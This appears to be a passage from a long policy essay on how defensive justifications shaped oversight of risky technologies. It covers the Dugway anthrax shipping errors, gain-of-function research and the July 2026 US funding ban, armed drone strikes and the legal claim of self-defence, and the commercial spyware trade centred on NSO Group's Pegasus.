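The warnings about accidents and weak oversight proved more accurate. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead spores. The sample had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that supplied killed anthrax to organisations developing tests and detectors. The Defense Department found that Dugway had sent 575 shipments of live spores to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Some had gone abroad, including to an American air base in South Korea. Several people took antibiotics as a precaution, but nobody fell ill.

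Investigators found that Dugway's method did not reliably kill the spores and that its checks were too weak to reveal this. Each recipient had trusted the label. The errors went unnoticed for more than a decade, even though the programme's purpose was to detect anthrax. These dangerous failures partly bore out GAO's warning that expansion would increase the risk of accidents, though they caused far less harm than they could have.

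There is less evidence that the defensive framing muted this warning. Congress held hearings on it, and the health and agriculture departments accepted GAO's recommendations. But the urgency of biodefence does explain why agencies built laboratories before counting them. GAO contrasts this with Britain, where a new high-containment laboratory had to notify a regulator before starting work and in some cases obtain its consent. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), which fund most American medical research, proposed replacing their safety guidelines for engineered genetic material with rules covering all biohazards.

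### Gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2024

*Gain-of-function research* gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. In 2011 two teams with American funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold important details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for a year, until January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government issued new rules a month later.

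Anthony Fauci and two other senior NIH officials defended the experiments in the Washington Post in December 2011. They argued that the threat came from nature, which might produce such a virus anyway, and that knowing which changes to look for could give the world time to prepare. Critics doubted that the knowledge would help much and feared that the virus would escape.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory doing such experiments had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his own laboratory, this could be expected less than once in 33 billion years. They disagreed mainly about whether the accident record of ordinary high-containment laboratories applied to one with extra safeguards. Past accidents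 cannot establish how well those safeguards work, but Fouchier's figure depends on people following procedures with a reliability that few institutions have ever shown.

By then, mishaps in government laboratories had strengthened the critics' case. In the summer of 2014, CDC workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom of their laboratory on the NIH campus. That October, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Agencies could grant exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

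The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic germ. Klotz and Koblentz, two specialists in germ-weapon control, thought its principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. The department's review covered only research that the department might fund, so it excluded research funded by the Pentagon.

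Covid-19 made the dispute far more bitter. Some people believe the virus came from research at a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases appeared, while others think the evidence suggests it came from wild or farmed animals. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence, and China has not released records that might settle the matter. It is therefore still not known whether gain-of-function research has started a pandemic, as some had warned it could.

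New federal rules followed in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave them an A minus but regretted that the public would learn little about individual experiments. The rules never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

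### The ban of July 2026

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to produce a new policy within 120 days. Ebright called the order a "major step", according to Reason (2025). Lipsitch supported it more cautiously. The NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the order's measures but warned that it threatened research that protects Americans.

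The new policy took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result:

1. making a germ or toxin more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
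2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it hardier or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. re-creating an extinct or eradicated germ.

A new federal body must review proposals that could lead to one of these outcomes. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban purely computational work and largely does not cover privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal money have to report privately funded work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

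Some supporters of stricter control were dissatisfied. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases. That intention is hard to prove, but the policy seems likely to have that effect. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable.

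The American Society for Microbiology also feared that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), an infection-control consultant asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. GAO had partly answered that question in 2009, when it found that oversight was fragmented and relied heavily on laboratories to police themselves.

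The policy contains no exemption for defence or classified research. It applies to every federal agency that conducts or funds life-science research, including work in the government's own laboratories. Agencies may ask for a faster review, within 30 days, of work that is "critical to national security", but the policy does not say that this can lift the ban. It also states that developing medical protection against germ weapons is not prohibited, and that officials should weigh this benefit against the possible harm.

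Those provisions overlap in threat assessment research. Read literally, the ban would probably have covered the Pentagon's Jefferson plan of 2001 to reproduce Russia's modified anthrax, but officials could still argue that the work was necessary to develop a better vaccine. The reviewers must report their recommendations publicly each year but omit anything that might compromise national security, so the public may never learn how they decide such a case.

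## 2001 to 2026: armed drones and the claim of self-defence

The Predator drone, which first flew in July 1994, began as a surveillance aircraft. American commanders used it over Bosnia and Kosovo to watch the ground for hours without risking a pilot. In *Predator's Big Safari*, Whittle (2011) describes it as slow, rather flimsy and lighter than an economy car, and writes that many experts doubted its future.

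Two frustrations led the US Air Force to arm the Predator drone. In the Kosovo war of 1999, Predator crews could see Serbian tanks but had to guide bomber pilots to them by describing the terrain and buildings. In the autumn of 2000, crews searching Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden, whose followers had bombed two American embassies in 1998, twice thought they had found him, but nobody could organise a strike in time. General John Jumper had already ordered engineers in June to fit the Predator with Hellfire anti-tank missiles. *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems RQ-1 Predator*, from the National Museum of the US Air Force, dates the first successful test to February 2001.

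A ground crew steers an armed drone through a satellite link and watches its video. To attack, they point a laser at the target, and the missile flies towards the reflected light. On 7 October 2001, a crew in the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia, who had been following the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, fired the first such missile in combat. It missed him but destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men whom, Whittle writes, officials "assumed to be Omar's bodyguards".

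### From criticising Israel to striking in Yemen

A *targeted killing* is a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. In 2001 Israel was openly killing Palestinian militants this way, often with missiles fired from helicopters, and the United States objected. That July the American ambassador, Martin Indyk, told Israeli television, "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that," according to the JCPA, an Israeli research institute. Al Bawaba's *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel* (2001) reports that the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, called the policy "not right". Israeli spokesmen called it "active self-defense", according to an account by ADC, an Arab American civil rights group, of its correspondence with the State Department.

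Not everyone in Washington agreed with Boucher. MERIP's *Israel, the US and Targeted Killings* (2003) reports that Vice President Dick Cheney saw "some justification" for Israel's killing of people who were plotting suicide bombings. The White House quickly restated its opposition.

On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone fired at a car in Yemen and killed Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, whom American officials suspected of helping to bomb the USS Cole in 2000. The missile also killed five other men, one an American. Sweden's foreign minister called the attack a "summary execution". Reporters asked Boucher how it fitted with his criticism of Israel's killings, and he replied that American objections had been "particular to that set of circumstances", according to VOA's *US Defends Alleged Attack in Yemen, Remains Opposed to Targeted Killings* (2002). This was partly true, because he had often argued that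 Israel's killings set back peace talks. But it does not account for Indyk's objection that such killings had no legal basis wherever they happened.

American criticism of Israel then almost stopped. MERIP found virtually no official comment on nine further Israeli killings between November 2002 and February 2003. A former White House official told the New York Times that the criticism had diminished as the administration moved against al-Qaeda.

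### A war without borders

The UN Charter forbids states from using force abroad except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. In peacetime, human rights law allows officials to kill only when there is no other way to save a life. In a war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters who have not surrendered, even if those fighters are asleep. The lawfulness of the Yemen strike therefore depended largely on whether there was a war there.

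Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the strike a clear case of extrajudicial killing. In the State Department's *Response to UNHCHR SR Report on Yemen Incident of 3 Nov 2002* (2003), the US government refused to comment on the facts. It argued that al-Qaeda was at war with the United States, listing attacks from Bali to Mombasa, and said Jahangir had no authority to consider the matter because the law of war applied. Officials muted her warning by using the claim of defence to deny that she could raise the question.

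The Obama administration kept the argument and extended it. In November 2011 government lawyers drafted a white paper, the Justice Department's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), on killing an American abroad who was a senior al-Qaeda leader. They set three conditions:

1. An informed, high-level official has decided that the person poses an imminent threat of violent attack.
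2. Capture is infeasible, and officials keep checking whether it has become feasible.
3. The operation follows the law of war, including its limits on harm to civilians.

"Imminent" normally has a strict meaning in international law. Lawyers often use a formula from a nineteenth-century dispute, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". The Justice Department proposed "a broader concept of imminence" that required no clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Its lawyers reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders were always plotting, that the government might not know of every plot, and that it might have only a brief chance to strike. An official could therefore treat a leader as an imminent threat if he had recently taken part in such plotting and there was no evidence that he had given it up.

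The argument addresses a real difficulty, because the hijackers of 11 September did not mass on a border, and a government that waited until they boarded the planes would have acted too late. But the lawyers' solution applies imminence to a person rather than an attack. Once officials decide that somebody is a senior plotter, he remains an imminent threat until he shows otherwise, and he may never learn that he needs to. Capture counts as infeasible if the country where he lives refuses to allow it. The lawyers added that no court was suited to checking any of this beforehand. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared the reasoning to assuming that a defendant is guilty and then asking whether a trial would be useful.

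The government had already acted on similar advice when the lawyers drafted the white paper. The Justice Department's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010) had considered the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American preacher in Yemen whom officials linked to a failed attempt to bomb an airliner. A drone killed him in September 2011. Weeks later, another drone strike killed his 16-year-old son, also an American, whom officials said they had not targeted. The public could not read the white paper until a journalist obtained it in 2013. A court forced the government to release the 2010 memorandum the following year (Common Dreams, *US Forced to Release Memo on Extrajudicial Drone Killing of US Citizen*, 2014).

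### Alston's warnings

Philip Alston, Jahangir's successor, published the best-known warning about drones in May 2010. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that reprints the rapporteurs' reports, gives the main passages. Alston did not want to ban drones. He thought a missile from a drone was legally no different from one fired by a helicopter, and that targeted killing could be lawful in a real war. His concerns were with how governments would use them:

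- *Loosened rules.* Because drones let a state kill without risk to its own forces, officials would be tempted to interpret the legal limits on killing too broadly.
- *Secrecy.* The CIA did not disclose whom it had killed, why, or what it did when civilians died, so nobody could hold it to account.
- *Spread.* More than 40 countries had drone technology, and several had or wanted armed versions. In a statement quoted by Raja, in *UN expert criticises targeted killings, US drone attacks*, Alston said that the "rules being set today" would govern what many states did tomorrow.
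- *Distance.* Crews who killed through a screen might develop a "Playstation" mentality.

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had defended the programme that March. He said the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, that its strikes followed the law, and that its procedures for choosing targets were "extremely robust". Alston called this evasive and summed it up as "You've got to trust us". Koh had indeed given outsiders no way to check his claims. Alston accepted that terrorism was a serious threat, but he thought intelligence agencies had "no place" in programmes that kill people abroad, as quoted in UNAMA's *UN independent expert voices concerns over the practice of targeted killings* (2010).

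The fourth warning has the least support and is partly borne out at best. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada watched a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, and played down signs that children were present. Helicopters then killed at least 23 civilians, and military investigators called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". But American military researchers found in 2013 that drone pilots suffered mental health problems about as often as pilots who flew in combat, which does not suggest that most of them thought they were playing a game.

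### Counting the dead

American officials often said that drones spared civilians as well as soldiers. A crew can watch a house for days and wait until a family leaves, which a pilot in a fast jet cannot do. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" in the past year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, replied that it had identified at least 45 civilians killed in that period.

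In July 2016 the US director of national intelligence published the first official total, which covered strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Pakistan had given its own figures to Ben Emmerson, the UN's rapporteur on counter-terrorism, for his 2013 report.

| Who counted | Where and when | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US director of national intelligence | Outside the main war zones, 2009–2015 | 473 | 64–116 |
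| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Same period | similar | 380–801 |
| Pakistani government | Pakistan, 2004–2013 | 330 | At least 400, and 200 more probable |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 430 | 424–969 |

Civilians made up between 2% and 5% of the dead according to official figures, but between about 17% and 25% according to the Bureau's figures for Pakistan.

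The gap arose partly because American officials could use intercepted calls and drone video that nobody else had, while journalists relied on local reporters, who often could not enter the area and sometimes heard only what militants wanted them to hear. The two sides also disagreed about who was a civilian. If a missile kills a commander and three unknown men in his car, an intelligence officer may count four fighters, while a reporter who later finds the families may count one fighter and three labourers. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as fighters unless evidence later cleared them. Officials denied this in 2016, but they did not list individual strikes, so outsiders could not compare the records case by case.

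Obama had ordered officials to publish such totals every year, but President Trump cancelled the order in 2019. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, describes families in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia whose relatives' deaths the United States has never acknowledged. These unacknowledged deaths bear out Alston's warning about secrecy, but officials weakened its effect by citing national security whenever they refused to give details.

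The counts show whether drones are worse than other weapons only when compared with the alternatives. The political scientist Avery Plaw made that comparison, and the New York Times reported his results in 2012. The highest of the four estimates he used put civilians at 20% of those killed by drones in Pakistan. Civilians made up 46% of those killed when the Pakistani army fought militants on the ground in the same region, and 41% in Israel's targeted killings. Emmerson also concluded that drones could reduce civilian casualties if crews kept strictly to the law of war, according to extracts from his report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

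In Afghanistan, however, Larry Lewis found from classified American records for 2010 and 2011 that a drone strike was ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed jet. He suspected that drone crews had less training in avoiding such casualties. Emmerson (2014) reported that the number of civilians killed or hurt by drones there tripled in 2013. So a drone seems safer for civilians than an artillery barrage or an army's advance through a town, but not necessarily safer than a jet flown by a well-trained pilot. Plaw's comparison also assumes that the alternative to a drone strike is another kind of attack. If a government would otherwise not have attacked, because it would not risk its pilots, every civilian killed is an additional death.

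### Kabul, August 2021

Both the broad idea of imminence and the claim of precision failed in an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from Islamic State's Afghan branch had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and intelligence officers expected another attack. Drone crews followed a white Toyota for eight hours, watched men load it with what they took for explosives, and fired when it stopped in a courtyard.

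The US military said a "self-defense" strike on a car had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport, and its most senior officer, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous". The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. New York Times reporters found that he had been giving colleagues lifts and filling containers with water for his family. The missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, and in December it decided not to punish anyone.

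The officers had a better reason than most to think an attack was close, and they had hours of video. Alston had written in 2010 that a drone's accuracy depends on the intelligence behind it, and here the missile hit what the crew aimed at. The military admitted the error within three weeks because it happened in a capital city full of journalists, whereas reporters could seldom reach strike sites in the mountains of Pakistan.

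### More states, armed groups and Ukraine

Drones have spread at least as far as Alston expected. Agnès Callamard, who later held his post, told the United Nations in 2020 that the world had entered a "second drone age". She cited the September 2019 attack on two Saudi oil plants with drones and cruise missiles. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, though some governments blamed Iran. The Institute for Economics and Peace counted 16 states using drones in conflict in 2018 and 40 in 2023. Over the same period, the number of armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack during the year rose from six to 91.

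Some governments have also copied the American legal argument. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet approved military action. The prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that the strike was self-defence against a man who was planning attacks in Britain. But other countries had their own reasons to want drones. Turkey built them partly because the United States would not sell it armed ones, and then sold them widely. Alston correctly predicted that armed drones would spread. He was only partly right that American rules would govern how others used them, since many users have offered no legal argument.

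Ukraine is the best case for armed drones as defence. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it had far more aircraft and artillery. Ukraine made up some of the difference with cheap drones, building more than two million in 2024. A Ukrainian legislator estimated in early 2025 that drones were causing about 70% of casualties on both sides. The debate about borderless war has little relevance to an army fighting an invasion on its own territory. A ban on armed drones in 2010 might have left Ukraine much weaker.

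Russia has the same kind of drones as Ukraine, and a UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone crews had committed a crime against humanity by hunting civilians in and around the city of Kherson, killing almost 150 people. The drones are also not purely defensive by Jervis's test, because they can enter the enemy's land. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy bombers at bases deep inside Russia. The bombers had been firing missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they were also part of Russia's nuclear forces, so Russian officials could see the attack as a threat to their deterrent.

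### Drones at home

In December 2011 the ACLU published a report on drones inside the United States. The ACLU accepted that drones could help with searches and fires, but warned that police would soon adopt them for more controversial purposes, and that without new privacy rules Americans faced routine aerial surveillance. It also wanted a ban on arming them. Customs and Border Protection had been flying unarmed Predators since 2005 to find smugglers and people crossing the border illegally.

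On 29 May 2020, US Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator drone over the George Floyd protests in Minneapolis, about 250 miles from the Canadian border. The New York Times found that the Department of Homeland Security had used drones, helicopters and planes to watch protests in 15 cities and recorded at least 270 hours of video. In June 2025 the border agency flew Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The agency said the drones were there to keep officers safe and were not monitoring lawful protest. Officers did face some violence in both cities, but a camera above a crowd also records the people protesting peacefully.

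This is function creep from border security to crowds, and the warning has partly come true. More than a thousand police departments now fly small drones, but most send them to particular incidents, and there is no sign yet of the constant aerial surveillance of whole cities that the ACLU feared. American police have not used drones to kill anyone. Christof Heyns, who held Alston's post in 2013, warned that some states might want armed drones for law enforcement. Haiti's government began using explosive drones against gangs in 2025, and in September one attack killed at least eight children in the capital.

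### The boat strikes

Obama had partly heeded the warnings in 2013, when he adopted rules for strikes outside war zones that required a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and near certainty that no civilian would die. But a president can change these rules alone, so they have protected people only as long as the president in office wanted them to. Trump relaxed them in 2017, Joe Biden restored much of them in 2022, and Trump relaxed them again in 2025.

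In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats that they said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and then also in the eastern Pacific. *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels* (Ceder and Sullivan, 2025) tracks the campaign. American forces have used drones for many of these attacks, along with crewed aircraft. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and was acting in self-defence.

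The wording resembles the case against al-Qaeda, but the facts differ. Al-Qaeda had killed almost 3,000 people in one morning, whereas the cartels sell drugs, mostly to willing buyers. Congress authorised force against those responsible for the al-Qaeda attacks but has not authorised a war against the cartels. Overdoses killed about 80,000 Americans in 2024, but most of those deaths involved fentanyl, which comes mainly over land from Mexico, while boats in these waters usually carry cocaine. Trump has said that each boat destroyed saves 25,000 lives. At that rate the campaign would have saved two million people, about 25 times the number who died of overdoses in 2024.

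The military's treatment of survivors also fits poorly with its claim to be fighting a war. In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, a second missile killed two men clinging to the wreckage. The Pentagon's manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Officials replied that the wreck might still have held drugs. When two men survived another attack that October, the United States sent them home instead of holding them as enemy fighters. Ecuador released the one who was its citizen because it had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

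American law requires a president to stop "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. As that limit approached, the administration said that the strikes were not hostilities, because drones launched from distant ships carried out most of them and the people on the boats could not endanger Americans. It thus used the weapon's safety for its user as a reason to ignore a limit on killing. This is the clearest evidence that Alston's warning about loosened rules was correct. The defensive argument had also helped defeat a safeguard openly in October 2025, when the Senate voted 51 to 48 against an attempt to stop the strikes. Before the vote, Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, argued that the president had a duty to protect Americans from the drugs.

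The campaign continued into late 2026. On 30 November the US military killed six people in the Caribbean, in its first disclosed strike in more than a month. It called them "narco-terrorists" but gave no names, nationalities or exact location, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that the strikes' legality remained in dispute. The next day, Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 249 deaths and 81 destroyed vessels. The Associated Press put the deaths at 246 or more and noted that the administration had offered little evidence of who the dead were.

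## The 2010s to 2026: spyware sold to fight terrorism and crime

The United States developed armed drones and phone surveillance largely for its own use. Few governments have the engineers to break into a modern phone, but many can afford to hire a company to do it. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traced a spyware market of 435 entities in 42 countries.

The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Its buyer can copy a phone's messages, photos and contacts, track its location, and switch on its microphone and camera, usually without the owner noticing. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect messages from Pegasus, which reads them on the phone itself. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for ten iPhones, or $115,000 per phone for the first ten. At that price a government has to choose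 its targets and cannot watch everybody, as the NSA did with phone records.

NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Israel controls Pegasus as it controls weapons, so the defence ministry must license every sale. In 2021 NSO said it had turned down $300 million of business on human rights grounds and had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016. But the ministry licenses the buyer and does not approve individual targets. It also has interests besides human rights to consider. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus sales to win diplomatic support.

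### The first warnings

In 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found European spyware in messages sent to activists in Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, made some of it. In 2014 Citizen Lab reported that somebody had used Hacking Team's product against Ethiopian journalists working abroad, and named 21 governments it suspected were customers. That April Amnesty International and other groups formed a coalition against the spyware trade, warning that repressive governments would use such tools to commit abuses.

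Hacking Team said that it sold only to governments, refused those on international blacklists and had outside experts review its sales. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including a €480,000 invoice to Sudan's intelligence service. The company had earlier told UN investigators who asked about Sudan only that it had no current business there.

NSO gave a similar answer in August 2016, after Citizen Lab found that somebody had tried to put Pegasus on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner. The company said its contracts required customers to use its products lawfully, to prevent and investigate crime. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over his social media posts. The Emirati authorities could therefore perhaps have claimed that they were investigating a crime, and a contract that relies on the customer's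 own laws does little to protect people whom those laws treat as criminals.

Amnesty backed a petition asking an Israeli court to cancel NSO's export licence after someone tried to infect the phone of one of its employees in 2018. The judge closed the hearings to the public on national security grounds and rejected the petition in July 2020. She found too little evidence and described the defence ministry's checks as strict.

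### Export controls and the researchers' objection

Governments had already tried to control the trade. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 they added to their control lists systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", which they defined, roughly, as software that gets past a device's protections to extract data or change how its programs run. Exporters would need a licence, but each government could decide whom to refuse. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence in 2015 and withdrew it only in 2016, after the leak. Israel is not a member, though it follows the Wassenaar lists.

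Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. To fix a flaw, somebody has to study how an attacker could exploit it and then tell the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Hacking contests reward people for finding flaws so that manufacturers can repair them. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of one in Japan that year, citing the difficulty of getting licences in Wassenaar countries.

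The researchers used a defensive argument against a safeguard, but they could point to the exact wording that caused the problem. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The cancelled contest partly bore out the warning. Governments acted on it before anyone could see whether the larger harm would follow, though American controls were delayed until 2022.

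### Who the targets were

In 2017 Citizen Lab reported that campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks in Mexico had received links meant to install Pegasus. Other targets were journalists and the international experts investigating the disappearance of 43 students. On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab reported a Pegasus infection on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was in touch with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi in Istanbul the next day. NSO denies that its technology had any part in the murder, and nobody has shown that it did.

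Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, when he was running the election campaign of Poland's main opposition. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. After a change of government, the prosecutor general told parliament in 2024 that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total does not show how many were legitimate suspects.

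Spain's government both used spyware and was targeted with it. In April 2022 Citizen Lab identified at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement as targets of spyware. The head of Spain's intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that courts had approved the surveillance of 18. The government also found Pegasus on the phones of the prime minister and the defence minister. *Σκάνδαλο Pegasus*, by Φραντζής, describes a July 2026 investigation by 14 news organisations that pointed to Morocco, which has denied using Pegasus.

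The warnings of 2012 to 2014 proved correct, but they had less effect because companies and licensing officials answered them with checks on buyers that did not protect the people targeted. The Israeli judge's confidence in those checks is an especially clear example, since evidence of abuse in several countries had been published by 2020.

### The Pegasus Project

In July 2021 Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, a journalists' organisation in Paris, gave 17 news organisations access to a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They said that, since 2016, NSO's customers had selected these numbers as being of interest. According to The Wire's *Meta says NSO continued Pegasus operations despite WhatsApp injunction, seeks contempt ruling* (2026), the Indian numbers included those of journalists, opposition politicians and officials. India's government has repeatedly declined to say whether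 it bought Pegasus.

NSO replied that the list had nothing to do with the company and was far too long. It said it had about 45 customers, averaging about 100 targets a year each. That makes 4,500 targets a year, or roughly 25,000 between 2016 and the middle of 2021. Both claims can be true if customers listed many people they never attacked.

Amnesty examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. It found successful infections on 23 and signs of an attempt on 14 more, which is hard to explain if the list had no connection with Pegasus. Those 37 phones were 55% of the ones tested, but Amnesty did not choose the phones at random, so little can be inferred about the other numbers. Nobody has publicly established who compiled the list. A number's presence on it is good evidence that someone was interested in that person, but does not prove that anyone hacked the person's phone.

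### What the police gained

Governments also credit spyware with catching dangerous people. According to the New York Times, Mexican officials used Pegasus to help capture the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, and European investigators used it to stop terrorist plots and break up a child-abuse ring with suspects in more than 40 countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that European police had been watching a man they suspected of planning a Christmas attack, but lost access to his phone after WhatsApp warned him and hundreds of other users about spyware.

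Shalev Hulio, then NSO's chief executive, told the American television programme 60 Minutes in 2019 that catching Guzmán had required intercepting a journalist, an actress and a lawyer, none of them criminals. A fugitive may be easiest to find through an innocent person, so finding a journalist among the targets does not prove abuse. A judge could weigh such a case in advance, but it is hard to think of a comparable reason for hacking supporters of a soft-drink tax. Outsiders also cannot check most of the claimed successes, or tell whether ordinary police work would have achieved them.

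A European Parliament inquiry in 2022 and 2023 faced the same difficulty, as most governments cited national security and gave it little information. NSO told the inquiry that it had sold its products to 14 EU countries and had ended contracts with two of them. The Parliament wanted countries to require a judge's approval in advance, limit spyware to serious cases and tell targets afterwards, but it did not seek a permanent ban. By mid-2025 the European Commission had not proposed a law to do this, so the governments' appeal to security had weakened the effect of this inquiry too.

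### Washington turns against NSO

The US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware companies NSO and Candiru on its trade blacklist in November 2021. The listing created a "presumption of denial" for anyone seeking a licence to sell them American technology, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The department said foreign governments had used the companies' tools against journalists, activists and embassy workers, among others. The same month, an Israeli newspaper reported that Israel had cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37.

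The United States had been a potential customer. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the FBI tried out Pegasus in late 2020 and early 2021. By March 2023, American officials had found or suspected commercial spyware on the phones of at least 50 government employees abroad. President Joe Biden then barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order left agencies free to use other products. NSO's defensive framing seems to have become much less persuasive in Washington once Americans were among the targets.

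### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, alleging that NSO had tried to infect about 1,400 devices through the messaging service and that the targets included more than 100 journalists and human rights defenders, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). NSO answered that Pegasus helped governments fight crime and protect national security, and that the company shared the legal immunity of the foreign officials it worked for. An appeals judge called this an "easy case" and rejected the immunity claim, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users* records that the trial judge was also unpersuaded that NSO merely followed its customers' directions.

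Israel's government seized NSO documents and edited the company's court filings to try to influence WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. WhatsApp still won in December 2024, when Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian laws against hacking.

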